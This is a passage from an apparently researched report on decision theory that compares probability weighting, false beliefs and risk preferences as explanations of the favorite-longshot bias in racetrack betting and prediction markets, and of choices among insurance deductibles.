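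They defend the step-by-step assumption with experiments that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1994, in which subjects tended not to reduce compound lotteries. Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Negative recency, randomization device choice, and reduction of compound lotteries* (2012), Kaivanto and Kroll offered subjects real-money lotteries that should be equivalent to anyone who reduces them. Subjects were not indifferent between the lotteries, and their choices suggested that they distorted the chance of a later step given an earlier one. This persisted when the experimenters controlled for difficulty with the arithmetic.

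But *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* reports no violations of reduction when each subject made one choice and played it for money. Violations appeared when subjects made many choices and the experimenters randomly picked one to pay. This random selection is itself a lottery, and racetracks have no equivalent because they settle every bet. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016), in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, also found mixed evidence. Hajimoladarvish and Shashidhara (2025), in *Using eye tracking to examine … compound lotteries*, concluded from subjects' choices and eye-tracking records that most subjects reduced the lotteries.

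These experiments do not overturn the racetrack result. Subjects who know every probability can multiply them, whereas a bettor looking at win odds has a separate figure for each horse and may well reason from one horse to the next. But the laboratory evidence is too divided to assume step-by-step reasoning in advance, so the compound prices support distortion and step-by-step reasoning only in combination, not either one alone.

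### What the test rejects

The prices are inconsistent with the idea that bettors in every pool value bets by the same rule, based only on the overall chance of winning and the final payout. This rules out the standard taste explanation, in which bettors know each bet's chance of winning and maximize expected utility. It also rules out a taste for skewness or bragging rights if that taste depends only on the size of the win, and probability weighting if bettors apply it to the overall chance, as in the usual rank-dependent model.

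Three other accounts remain possible. The simplest is that bettors have false beliefs about the horses. Someone who overestimates a longshot's chance can reason correctly about an exacta, by multiplying the chances she believes in, and still arrive at the distortion rule.

Another possibility is that bettors know the chances but weight each step's probability separately, without first combining the steps into one overall probability. Laboratory support for this explanation is weak. Hajimoladarvish (2018), in *How do people reduce compound lotteries?*, did not reject the general principle behind step-by-step evaluation, but found no support for combining it with rank-dependent weighting.

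Love of risk could also explain the exacta prices if bettors value the bet one step at a time. Suppose a bettor knows the true chances and treats the exacta as two successive win bets, judging each by its odds and not by the final amount. If she is just willing to bet $1 on the first horse at 4/1, and then to stake the whole $5 payout on the second at 7/1, she will accept a total payout of $40, or odds of 39/1. The distortion rule gives the same price, although this bettor does not distort any probabilities. Expected utility theory rules her out because it values only final outcomes. Still, the example shows that the test distinguishes step-by-step valuation from overall valuation more clearly than it distinguishes probability distortion from a taste for risk.

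The conclusion also depends on the same kind of bettor setting the prices in every pool. If people who bet exactas are more skilled or less fond of risk than those who bet on winners, a curve estimated from win bets could misprice exactas even if it describes win bettors correctly. Or bettors may enjoy cheering for an underdog, a pleasure that an exacta on two ordinary horses does not provide.

*Inferring Risk Preferences Using Synthetic Win Bets in Horse Betting "Exotic" Markets* (O'Connor, 2008) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. A bettor can construct a win bet on horse A by buying every trifecta in which A finishes first. If bettors multiply distorted chances at each step, and their chances for second and third place add up to one, this synthetic bet should cost the same as an ordinary win bet and show the same favorite-longshot bias. O'Connor found that this bias poorly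 described the returns on synthetic bets made from either trifectas or superfectas, which require the first four horses in order. The returns instead suggested that bettors disliked variability and liked skewness. O'Connor agrees with Snowberg and Wolfers that bettors do not love risk, but explains the prices with an ordinary risk-averse utility function. Prices on the prediction market Kalshi for parlays, which pay only if several events all happen, allow a similar comparison with a different group of bettors.

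Even if bettors distort each step, compound prices cannot show whether the distortion is a false belief or a preference, because both lead to the same price for every exacta that bettors judge step by step. One way to tell them apart is to change an outcome's rank while holding its chance fixed.

Snowberg and Wolfers suggest that "debiasing" a bettor could substantially reduce what gambling costs her. Giving her accurate odds could do that only if her distortion is a false belief about the probabilities.

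## What do other betting and prediction-market data add?

Economists studying racetrack odds reached different conclusions about bettors largely because they started from different assumptions. Newer data from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on elections, sports and other events, contain much more detail about who traded and how.

### What the racetrack studies assumed

Jullien and Salanié (2000) assumed that a typical bettor knows every horse's true chance of winning and finds all the horses in a race equally good bets. Given a formula for this bettor's preferences, the odds imply each horse's chance, because the chances in a race must add up to one. They looked for the formulas that made the actual winners of their British races most probable. The rank-dependent weighting curves were very close to a straight line, and only the version with Prelec's function fit detectably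 better than expected utility. Separate weights for winning and losing, as in cumulative prospect theory, fit better. Charpin studied French bets from 2013 to 2015 and found that both kinds of weighting fit better than expected utility.

Gandhi's 2007 study assumed expected utility and correct beliefs, so only preferences could explain the odds. Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, also assumed correct beliefs, but let bettors differ and weight probabilities nonlinearly. Their key assumption is that bettors can be ranked from most cautious to boldest, so that if one bettor prefers the longer shot of two horses, every bolder bettor does too.

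Suppose that bettors can be ranked from most cautious to boldest, that they all bet the same amount, and that 60% of the money in a race is on the favorite, 30% on the next horse and 10% on the longshot. The boldest tenth must then have chosen the longshot, and a bettor at the edge of that tenth must find the longshot and the middle horse about equally good. This edge falls at different points in the ranking in races with different odds, so comparing many races shows how preferences vary. In US races, expected utility fit very poorly even when bettors' preferences were allowed to differ, and nonlinear probability weighting was crucial. The results also suggested that bettors differ in several ways, so a single ranking may be too simple.

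Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, made nearly the opposite assumption, that bettors are all risk-neutral and differ only in their beliefs, which scatter around the true chances. Each bets on the horse with the highest expected return by her own estimate. Two groups of such bettors were enough to reproduce the favorite-longshot bias in 176,652 North American races from 2003 to 2006. About 72% of the bettors have almost exactly the right beliefs. The estimated spread implies that they typically judge a 10% chance to be between 9.6% and 10.4%, while the others could easily judge it to be 5% or 19%.

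This model explained the odds better than one in which bettors differ in their taste for risk, and better than one in which a single typical bettor weights probabilities. Neither comparison included a model in which bettors weight probabilities differently from one another, the explanation Chiappori and colleagues favor. Each team's assumptions ruled out the other's explanation, so the two results don't refute each other.

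Gandhi and Serrano-Padial's most direct evidence comes from maiden races, which are for new horses. The bias was much stronger in these races than in others at the same track on the same day. They attribute this to bettors disagreeing more when they have less information, with the proportions of well-informed and badly informed bettors unchanged. A taste for large prizes should not change from one race to the next, but probability weighting might if people treat vague chances differently from familiar ones.

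### How a market can be biased when most bettors are not

A small minority of bettors can create the bias. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial give an example that amounts to a race between two horses, one with a 0.9% chance and the other with a 99.1% chance. Ninety-nine bettors know this, and one thinks the longshot's chance is slightly above 1%. If each bets a dollar, the longshot gets 1% of the money, and a bet on it loses 10% on average before the track's cut. A researcher who fitted one typical bettor to these odds would conclude that the crowd overestimates longshots, even though 99 of the 100 bettors know the true chances.

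Private information can have the same effect even if nobody makes a mistake. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*, by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, analyzes bettors who each know something different and must bet before they see the final odds. Suppose two horses look equally good, and ten bettors each get an independent tip that is right 60% of the time and bet a dollar on the horse it favors. If six of them back horse A, it has 60% of the money, but the ten tips together imply a 69% chance of winning. The other horse has 40% of the money but a 31% chance. Bettors would correct these odds if they could bet again after seeing them, but by then betting has closed. With twenty bettors and the same 60–40 split, horse A's chance would be 84%, so the bias grows as more informed people bet.

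In *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (2009), Ottaviani and Sørensen find a similar bias in prediction markets if traders start with different opinions and can invest only limited amounts. Good news about an event raises the price of its contract, so optimists can afford fewer contracts, and the price rises less than the news alone would justify. Contracts on likely events are therefore too cheap, and those on unlikely events too expensive.

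Bookmakers can also produce the bias by protecting themselves against insiders, as the economist Hyun Song Shin showed in the early 1990s. In a simplified version, insiders hold $2 of every $100 that people are ready to bet and always put it on the winner, while everyone else spreads the other $98 across the horses in proportion to their true chances. Insiders then account for $2 of the $51 bet on a winner that had a 50% chance, but $2 of the $2.98 bet on a winner that had a 1% chance. To break even on each horse, the bookmaker has to charge 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the 50% horse wins, and about 3 cents for the same ticket on the 1% horse. Ordinary bettors therefore lose, on average, about 2% of what they bet on the 50% horse and 66% of what they bet on the 1% horse, even though they have the chances right and no taste for risk.

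Shin's explanation can't apply to American tracks, where no bookmaker sets the odds, but it may contribute to the bias in Britain. Jullien and Salanié set it aside, arguing that ordinary bettors still choose among the odds on offer, whatever the bookmaker's reasons for them.

In each of these cases, the price comes from many people's decisions and need not match what any one of them would choose or believe. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a result by the economist Charles Manski. If traders care only about average profit and put all their money into the contract they prefer, a price of 10 cents can reflect an average belief anywhere from 1% to 19%. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that, when traders share a utility function, prices always equal their average belief only if that function is logarithmic. An assistant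 that inferred Maria's preferences from track odds could therefore attribute to her a distortion that most bettors don't have.

### Losses on Kalshi

Kalshi is a US exchange where traders buy Yes or No contracts that pay $1 if they are correct. A "maker" posts an offer, and a "taker" accepts it. Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Yes contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025. For each contract, they recorded the last price before the market closed and, where available, daily prices up to ten days earlier. Counting both sides of every trade gave 313,972 prices.

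Buyers lost over 60% of the money they put into contracts that cost less than 10 cents, but made a small profit on those above 50 cents. The pattern appeared in both thinly and heavily traded markets, and for both small and large trades, so low stakes alone do not explain it.

Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%. Apart from fees, a trade only moves money between the two sides, but both can show an average loss because these averages weight each contract equally instead of each dollar, as Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) explain in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*. A 5-cent contract that loses returns −100%, while the 95-cent contract on the other side of the trade returns only 5.3%.

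Bürgi and colleagues built a model to explain these returns. Traders maximize their expected profit according to their own beliefs. For an event with a true chance of p, those beliefs have an average of

μ = p + β(0.5 − p)

and scatter around it with a standard deviation of σ. With β at 0.09 and σ at 0.107, the model closely matched the returns of both makers and takers. Bürgi and colleagues call this bias modest, and in percentage points it is. But it turns a 5% chance into 9% and a 1% chance into 5.4%, which is not far from the 6.7% that Prelec's function gives when γ is 0.65.

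The model did not fit the data when it allowed for disagreement but no bias (β = 0). It then predicts that makers profit at every price, and most on cheap contracts, but real makers lost money on cheap contracts. This is evidence that Kalshi's traders are biased on average and do not merely disagree. However, as Bürgi and colleagues acknowledge, this result depends on the simplifying assumption that opinions scatter as widely around a 1% chance as around a 50% chance. Their model also assumes from the start that traders have no taste for risk, and β could measure either probability weighting or a false belief.

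### Yes bets, late bets and parlays

Some of the mispricing on Kalshi has little to do with longshots. Bartlett and O'Hara analyzed 41.6 million trades in single-name markets, which are about one person or company, and broad markets, which are about quantities such as inflation or a stock index. In single-name markets, the price of Yes was on average 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which the events happened, compared with 0.2 points in broad markets. The single-name gap was widest for contracts in the middle of the price range, where Yes contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents paid out only 37% of the time.

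A Yes contract and a No contract with the same price and the same chance of paying are the same gamble, so neither a taste for large prizes nor extra weight on small chances explains why traders treat them differently. Traders may instead overestimate the chance of events that people talk about, or they may enjoy betting that something will happen more than betting that it won't.

In Kalshi's single-name markets, makers gained more from optimistic buyers than they lost to informed traders. They earned 1.91 cents per contract, more than twice as much as in broad markets, where they faced fewer informed traders. Contracts on Kalshi are overpriced even though no one there can set odds as Shin's bookmaker does, so his mechanism isn't needed to produce overpricing.

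Prices can also be accurate hours before a market closes and badly wrong in the final minutes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices closely matched results between four hours and half an hour before a market closed. But hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents in the last ten minutes almost never won.

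Moshrefi fits Prelec's function to these late trades and describes the distortion as the reverse of the usual one because the exponent is above 1. But the fitted curve gives the win rate at each price, while Prelec's function gives the weight on each true chance. Swapping the axes turns an exponent above 1 into one below 1, so the distortion is in the usual direction and longshots are overpriced. Moshrefi also suggests that traders with losing positions insure themselves by buying the other side. That would push up the price of the team in the lead, yet those teams were underpriced. It seems more likely that some traders are slow to give up on a team that is behind. Bürgi and colleagues mention an earlier study of the InTrade exchange that also found losing teams' prices were too high in the last 15 minutes.

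The pattern differs again in temperature markets on Polymarket, another large prediction market. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that longshots were slightly overpriced 30 to 48 hours before the day's peak temperature. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about ten points. A fixed way of weighting probabilities could not by itself make favorites underpriced late in hockey markets and overpriced late in weather markets, so either the traders or their information must differ.

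Moshrefi's parlay data allow a partial comparison with racetrack exactas. The sample has 12,639 parlay trades. Each leg of a parlay was a different game, between half an hour and four hours from its close. Parlays with two to four legs typically cost almost exactly the product of their legs' prices. The median premium over that product was 1% for five legs, 7% for eight and 31% for eleven, though very few parlays were that long.

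These prices can't be used to repeat Snowberg and Wolfers's test. If single bets are accurately priced, there is no bias to carry over to parlays, and both the taste rule and the distortion rule predict that a parlay's price is the product of the single-bet prices. The premium on long parlays could reflect a taste for very large prizes, extra weight on very small overall chances, or a markup by sellers.

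Parlays priced at 30 cents also won only about 24% of the time, and the premiums on all but the longest parlays are too small to explain this. Perhaps the legs that parlay bettors chose were overpriced even though the average contract was not. The bettors may also have been unlucky, since two weeks of games is a short period.

### Following traders on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, tracked 588 million trades by 2.48 million individual Polymarket accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They compared the price of each purchase with the contract's final payout and found that the average return on longshots could be positive or negative, depending on how they averaged.

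| Average over purchases below 10 cents | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% |

One event can have many contracts, such as one for each candidate in a presidential election. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money. The loss per dollar is the largest of the three figures and the least certain, because a few big wins or losses can change it substantially. Kalshi's loss of over 60% also weights contracts equally, so weighting does not explain why it is so much larger than the 6.30% here.

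The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency markets but absent in sports, where longshots made money on average, though not reliably. Either a general tendency to misjudge small chances or a general taste for long odds should have affected sports as well.

Longshot bets lost 29% of the money spent in the markets with the most previous trading, compared with 4% to 7% in less active ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen's reasoning predicts this if markets with heavier trading have more independently informed traders. But people on Polymarket can keep trading after they see the price, so the mechanism should be weaker there than at a racetrack.

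Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe doubt that misjudged odds are the full explanation, since prices were most wrong in the middle of the range. Contracts at 35 to 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, while below 10 cents the error never exceeded about half a point. But half a point is a large error when the chance itself is tiny, which weakens the objection. The average longshot cost 1.17 cents and paid out about 0.94% of the time, a 19% loss. Racetrack bettors who treat a 0.39% chance as 0.81% are also off by less than half a point. Misjudged odds are harder to reconcile with the sports results, or with the fact that the errors changed direction from one price to the next among longshots.

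Some accounts keep buying longshots. Each month, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest recent tendency to buy them, after adjusting for how much and in what markets they traded. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. Among those that could be classified again six months later, 30% were still in the top tenth, three times the share expected by chance. Accounts in the top tenth lost 22.0% on their longshots, compared with 20.3% for other accounts.

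Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count the similar returns as evidence against the idea that a distinct group of risk-loving traders sustains the bias. But two people who buy the same contract at the same price get the same return, whatever their reasons. Someone with a taste for longshots would buy more of them without losing more on each dollar. Almost three-quarters of the longshot money came from other accounts, which is better evidence because it shows that a small group of devoted buyers can't be the only cause.

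Experience did not eliminate the losses either. The least experienced fifth of accounts lost 38% on longshots and the most experienced fifth lost 22%. Part of the difference may come from the markets they chose, since the most experienced traders did only 0.8 percentage points better than the average purchase in the same market and week at nearly the same price. If false beliefs cause the losses, trading experience does little to correct those beliefs.

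Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that their results do not identify a single cause, and neither do those from Kalshi or the racetracks. They could not test whether each longshot's price reflects the views of the traders most optimistic about it, because the accounts record only what traders bought, not what they believed.

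## What further evidence can separate utility, probability weighting and belief?

Betting records show what people bought at the prices the market offered. Researchers can learn more if they write the questions themselves or observe people choosing from a menu with several options. They can then look for comparisons in which utility, probability weighting or belief cancels out.

### Measuring utility without knowing the weights

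A common way to measure utility is to ask what sure amount a person would accept in place of a gamble, but probability weighting biases this measurement. Someone who values every extra dollar equally and has a γ of 0.65 treats a 50% chance as 45.5%, so she would accept a sure $45.50 in place of a 50% chance of $100. A researcher who assumed expected utility would wrongly conclude that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before.

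Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed the trade-off method to avoid this problem. In one experiment, subjects imagined choosing between two investments whose returns depended on which of two candidates won a foreign election. They received no probabilities, only the information that candidate 1's party had been more successful in the past but was running a poor campaign. The first question had this form, with payoffs in thousands of German marks:

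| | Candidate 1 wins | Candidate 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Common investment | 80 | 100 |
| New investment | 10 | Y |

Each subject filled in the Y that made the two investments equally attractive. Among 13 finance researchers, the average Y was 215. The next question replaced the 100 with the subject's own answer and asked for a new Y, which averaged 345. Two more rounds gave averages of 503 and 709.

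Treat these averages as one person's answers, and let π be the weight she gives to a win for candidate 2. Her first answer implies

π · u(215) + (1 − π) · u(10) = π · u(100) + (1 − π) · u(80)

which can be rearranged as

π · [u(215) − u(100)] = (1 − π) · [u(80) − u(10)]

Her second answer gives the same equation with 345 and 215 in place of 215 and 100:

π · [u(345) − u(215)] = (1 − π) · [u(80) − u(10)]

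The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing both by π leaves

u(345) − u(215) = u(215) − u(100)

The weight cancels whether it is an accurate belief, a false one or a distorted version of either, as long as it is above zero and stays the same from one question to the next. It stays the same under rank-dependent weighting because a win for candidate 2 always brings the larger payoff, so its rank never changes.

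The amounts 100, 215, 345, 503 and 709 are therefore equally spaced in utility. The gaps between them are 115, 130, 158 and 206, so the person needs more and more money to gain the same amount of utility. This is diminishing marginal utility, measured without assuming anything about the election odds.

Wakker and Deneffe used the same method for years of life. Subjects imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation without knowing which disease it was. Starting from 6 years, the 41 people with usable answers gave averages of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The curvature of utility did not differ significantly from that for money. But when the questions compared a sure outcome with a gamble at stated odds, people were much more cautious about years of life than about money. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that this extra caution comes from departures from expected utility,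 since the utility curves are similar.

### From utility to weights

Once a researcher has amounts that are equally spaced in utility, one more set of questions reveals the weights. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, describes this second step, which Mohammed Abdellaoui introduced in 2000. Call the equally spaced amounts x₀, x₁ and so on up to xₙ. The researcher offers xᵢ for sure, or a gamble that pays xₙ with probability p and x₀ otherwise, and varies p until the person finds them equally good. Since xᵢ is i/n of the way up the utility scale,

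w(pᵢ) = i/n

In the election example, 345 is halfway between 100 and 709 in utility. If a person finds a sure 345 just as good as a 56% chance of 709 with 100 otherwise, she gives the 56% chance a weight of one half. Under expected utility, she would find the two options equally good at a 50% chance.

Wakker and Deneffe had asked questions of this form to test expected utility, so Abdellaoui's formula also applies to their data. The table shows the average chance people needed at each level of weight, along with two predictions.

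| Weight | Expected utility | Prelec's function, γ = 0.65 | Money | Years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 19.2% | 35.8% | 53.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 56.6% | 56.3% | 69.8% |
| 75% | 75% | 86.3% | 79.3% | 87.5% |

The questions stated these chances, so misperceived odds cannot explain why the answers differ from expected utility. For money, the answer at the midpoint is almost exactly what Prelec's function predicts. But the function also predicts that people would accept less than a 25% chance at the first point, where they demanded 35.8%. These subjects underweighted the better outcome at all three points, and much more strongly for years of life than for money.

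The form of the question may explain part of this. Wakker and Deneffe note that earlier studies using the same form also found very high risk aversion. If people are especially drawn to a sure outcome, that attraction is counted in w. The samples were also small, with 35 people answering questions about money and 20 about years of life, and all the payoffs were imaginary.

The trade-off method also carries errors forward, because each answer becomes part of the next question. Blavatskyy shows that the errors are largest in the middle of the chain when the researcher fixes the two ends of the utility scale at 0 and 1, whereas Wakker and Deneffe expected them to be largest at the end. Halving the weight of the event whose payoff changes quadruples the variance of the errors. To reduce the errors, a researcher can first find the probability that a person weights as one half, then use it in place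 of 50% in ordinary sure-amount questions to measure utility. For someone with γ at 0.65, that probability is 56.6%.

The midweight method of van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) requires much less information about utility. It finds a probability whose weight is midway between two other weights. Suppose a researcher knows only that 100, 215 and 345 are equally spaced in utility for a particular person. That person is indifferent between a 50% chance of 215 and a probability q of 345, where both gambles otherwise pay 100. Relative to 100, 345 adds twice as much utility as 215, so q must have half the weight of 50%. Under expected utility q is 25%, and with γ at 0.65 it is about 16%. The method also works for events with unknown probabilities.

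For such events, a decision weight still combines belief with attitude. *Choice-Based Elicitation and Decomposition of Decision Weights for Gains and Losses* (Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber, 2005) measured utility with the trade-off method and inferred decision weights from the sure amounts people would accept in place of uncertain gambles. It then split those weights into components. It relied only on choices, whereas Fox and Tversky had also asked people to judge the probabilities.

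### What deductible choices reveal

Insurance purchases allow a similar separation outside the laboratory if customers can choose among at least three deductibles. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a household that has a 5% risk of a claim and would pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. The household may have linear utility and act as if the risk were 10%, since 10% of $500 is $50, or it may act on the true 5% and have a strongly curved utility function.

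The two explanations imply different payments for the next cut, from $500 to $250. A household that acts on a 10% risk would pay $25 for it. A household with curved utility cares most about avoiding the largest losses, so it would pay only $18.61. Observing what a household would pay for each of the two cuts is enough to separate curvature from the decision weight.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this reasoning to 4,170 households that had bought car and home insurance from a large US company. They predicted each household's risk of a claim from more than 1.2 million yearly records for each type of insurance. The households paid a lot to avoid small risks. For comprehensive car coverage, the average risk of a claim was 2.1%, so raising the deductible from $500 to $1,000 would cost a household about $10.50 a year on average and save it about $23 in premiums. Only 3.6% of households chose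 the $1,000 deductible.

The estimates imply that households act as if a 2% risk were 8.3%, a 5% risk 11.1% and a 10% risk 15.6%, adding about six percentage points each time. Once the model allowed for this distortion, the estimated coefficient of risk aversion fell to a twentieth of its value under expected utility. Utility curvature still had a detectable effect, but the distortion generally mattered more.

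These weights may also include a dislike of disappointment. In a model by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people feel a loss when an outcome is worse than they expected, so a household acts on

Ω(μ) = μ · [1 + Λ(1 − μ)]

Here μ is the true risk, Ω(μ) is the decision weight and Λ measures the strength of the feeling. This model alone cannot explain the estimates. Turning a 2% risk into 8.3% requires Λ to be about 3.2, but the same value would turn a 10% risk into 39% instead of 15.6%.

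Combined with probability weighting, however, this kind of loss aversion could account for much of the distortion. If Λ is 1, a weighting function that raises 5% only to 5.7% would produce the estimated 11.1%. Barseghyan and colleagues' 2018 survey shows that choices among gambles cannot separate this type of loss aversion from rank-dependent weighting, however many outcomes the gambles have. A measured w may therefore include some of both.

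The deductible estimates also do not show whether households misjudge their risks. The model assumes that households' beliefs match the predicted claim rates, and Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that false beliefs would produce the same choices.

Differences among households give conflicting hints. Households that acted as if one of their risks was unusually high tended to do so for the others too, as they would if the distortion were a personal trait. But households varied most in how they treated the risk of comprehensive claims, the rarest kind. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that people may have more accurate beliefs about events that happen more often.

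### Changing an event's rank

Choices about a single event cannot separate probability weighting from false belief, because the event's rank among the outcomes never changes. An accident is worse than no accident whatever deductible a household chooses, just as winning a bet on a horse is always better than losing it.

In their shorter 2013 paper, Barseghyan and colleagues propose studying people who face several events and whose options rank those events differently. If a household insures its car and its home under separate policies, the worse outcome is the loss with the higher deductible. Reversing which deductible is higher therefore changes the rank-dependent weights but not any false beliefs about the probability of each loss, as in the earlier example of swapping two horses' prizes.

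Barseghyan and colleagues illustrate this with a curve from their deductible estimates:

π(μ) = 0.061 + 1.186μ − 2.634μ²

Suppose each loss has a 9% risk, and ignore the small chance of both happening. The weight on a single 9% risk, π(0.09), is 14.6%. The risk of either loss is 18%, and π(0.18) is 18.9%. Under rank-dependent weighting, the larger loss gets 14.6% and the smaller loss gets only the difference, 4.3%. If the curve instead describes false beliefs, each loss gets 14.6% regardless of its size.

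This affects which deductibles people choose. For example, suppose two households value every additional dollar equally and have $500 deductibles on both their home and car policies. Lowering the deductible to $250 costs $15 for the home policy and $45 for the car policy.

A household with false beliefs values each reduction at 14.6% of $250, or $36.60. It accepts the home offer and rejects the car offer, so its deductibles differ. For a household with rank-dependent weights, lowering only one deductible makes that loss the smaller of the two, so the reduction is worth 4.3% of $250, or $10.70. Lowering both is worth 18.9% of $250, or about $47, but costs $60. This household keeps both deductibles at $500. Rank-dependent weighting therefore tends to produce equal deductibles, even when the two policies have different prices.

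Barseghyan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated households. They created one population of 5,000 with false beliefs and another with rank-dependent weights. They used the same curve for both and adjusted utility so that the average household was about equally cautious in each. The correlation between a household's two deductibles was 0.05 with false beliefs and 0.70 with rank-dependent weights. They then fitted a false-belief model to the second population's choices, letting beliefs, risk aversion and random noise vary. The best fit produced a correlation of only 0.03.

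The simulation shows that such data could separate the two explanations, but it doesn't show which one describes real households. Real people may choose equal deductibles for other reasons, such as an agent's recommendation or a rule of thumb. Among the 4,170 actual households, $500 was the most common deductible for each of the three types of coverage, so many would have had matching deductibles even if they had chosen each one separately.

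The test also requires people to think about their policies together. When Barseghyan and colleagues estimated the distortion from real choices, they assumed that people consider each policy separately, partly because psychological research suggests that people often make such decisions one at a time. A household that considers only its car policy faces a single event, so its choice again provides no evidence about rank.

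A lack of clustering would not prove that households have false beliefs either. In the original version of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people weight each probability separately and ignore rank. Someone who did this would give both 9% losses a weight of 14.6%, as would a household with false beliefs. Conversely, if people come to believe that an accident is more likely because it would cost them more, their beliefs change with the deductible and can look like rank-dependent weighting.

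### Measuring beliefs directly

Researchers can also try to measure beliefs directly. One approach, which Abdellaoui and Wakker trace to Bruno de Finetti (1937) and Leonard Savage (1954), is to infer beliefs from bets on events. If a person would rather receive $100 if it rains tomorrow than $100 if a certain horse wins, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. The prize is the same, so the curvature of her utility does not affect her choice. Neither does probability weighting, as long as she gives more weight to more likely events.

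A researcher can turn this ordering into numbers by finding her matching probability, the known chance of winning a prize that she finds as good as an uncertain bet on the same prize. Playing one of her choices for real can give her a reason to answer carefully. But as with Wakker's urn, a dislike of unknown odds can still affect her answer.

Other payment schemes are more vulnerable to weighting. Suppose a researcher asks someone to report the probability r of an event and pays

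$100 · [1 − (1 − r)²] if it happens, and $100 · (1 − r²) if it does not

A person who maximizes her average payment should report what she believes. If she believes the event has a 10% chance and reports 10%, she receives $19 if it happens and $99 if it does not. Suppose instead that she has rank-dependent weights with γ at 0.65. The better payment has a 90% chance, which she weights as 79.3%, so the worse payment gets the remaining 20.7% of the weight. Her best report is then 20.7%, which raises the worse payment to about $37 and lowers the better one only to about $96. Her belief is correct, but a researcher who treated her report as her belief would conclude that she overestimates the chance by a factor of two.

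A researcher can correct for distortion in a person's reported probabilities by first asking for reports on events with known odds. If the person reports 20.7% for a stated 10% chance, a report of 20.7% about a horse race implies a belief of 10%.

Researchers can also ask people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy and combine the answers with real decisions. According to the 2018 survey by Barseghyan and colleagues, Wolf and Pohlman (1983) combined one US government securities dealer's bids in 28 Treasury bill auctions over 20 weeks with the dealer's own forecasts of short-term returns. The bids implied about four times as much risk aversion as the dealer's answers about six hypothetical gambles.

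Because Wolf and Pohlman used the dealer's own forecasts, the difference doesn't depend on whether those forecasts were accurate. But Wolf and Pohlman assumed expected utility, so probability weighting could have affected both measurements. The result also depends on the dealer having bid according to the stated forecasts, and a person's considered answer to a question about probability may differ from the hunch they act on.

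### Correcting beliefs

Another test is to tell people the true odds and see whether their choices change, as in the earlier example of a track that prints each horse's chances. Unlike a survey, this doesn't require people to state the beliefs they were acting on. Suppose a household faces a 5% risk but acts as if the risk were 11.1%, and values every dollar equally. It would pay $55.50 to lower its deductible by $500, but only $25 if it acted on the true risk.

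If the household learns the true risk and will pay an amount in between, both false belief and weighting may matter. If it will pay $40, for example, it is still acting as if the chance were 8%. False belief then accounts for 3.1 of the original 6.1 points of distortion, leaving 3 points for weighting or other preferences.

A fair test needs a comparison group, because prices and attitudes can change for other reasons. A researcher could give the information to a randomly chosen half of the households and compare the two groups' later choices. People may still not believe the figure, or may think it doesn't apply to them. For example, a driver who hears that similar households have a 5% risk may think she is less careful than they are. If her choices don't change, the researcher needs to ask what she now believes before attributing the remaining distortion to probability weighting.

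### When the event changes the value of money

Most of these methods assume that a dollar is worth the same whichever event occurs. If it isn't, the same bet can fit different beliefs. Suppose a sports fan would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if her team wins. She may think the team has a 60% chance. Or she may think it has a 50% chance but value an extra dollar 1.5 times as much after a victory, when she wants to celebrate. At a price of 60 cents, she would gain 40 cents if the team wins and lose 60 cents otherwise. With even odds, these balance because the 40-cent gain is worth 1.5 × 40 = 60 cents to her.

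Economists call this event-dependent or state-dependent utility. It also distorts matching probabilities. This fan would be indifferent between the ticket and a lottery with a known 60% chance of $1, even though she believes her team has only a 50% chance of winning. If she instead valued money more after a defeat, as consolation, she would appear pessimistic about her team.

Insurance raises the same problem, since money may be worth more after a fire or an accident. For a household with otherwise linear utility, a dollar would have to be worth about 2.4 times as much after a claim to make a 5% risk look like 11.1%. The multiple would be 4.4 for a 2% risk and 1.7 for a 10% risk, so no single multiple can explain all the deductible estimates. But the multiple could differ between kinds of accident, and the rarest claims in the data came mostly from one type of coverage.

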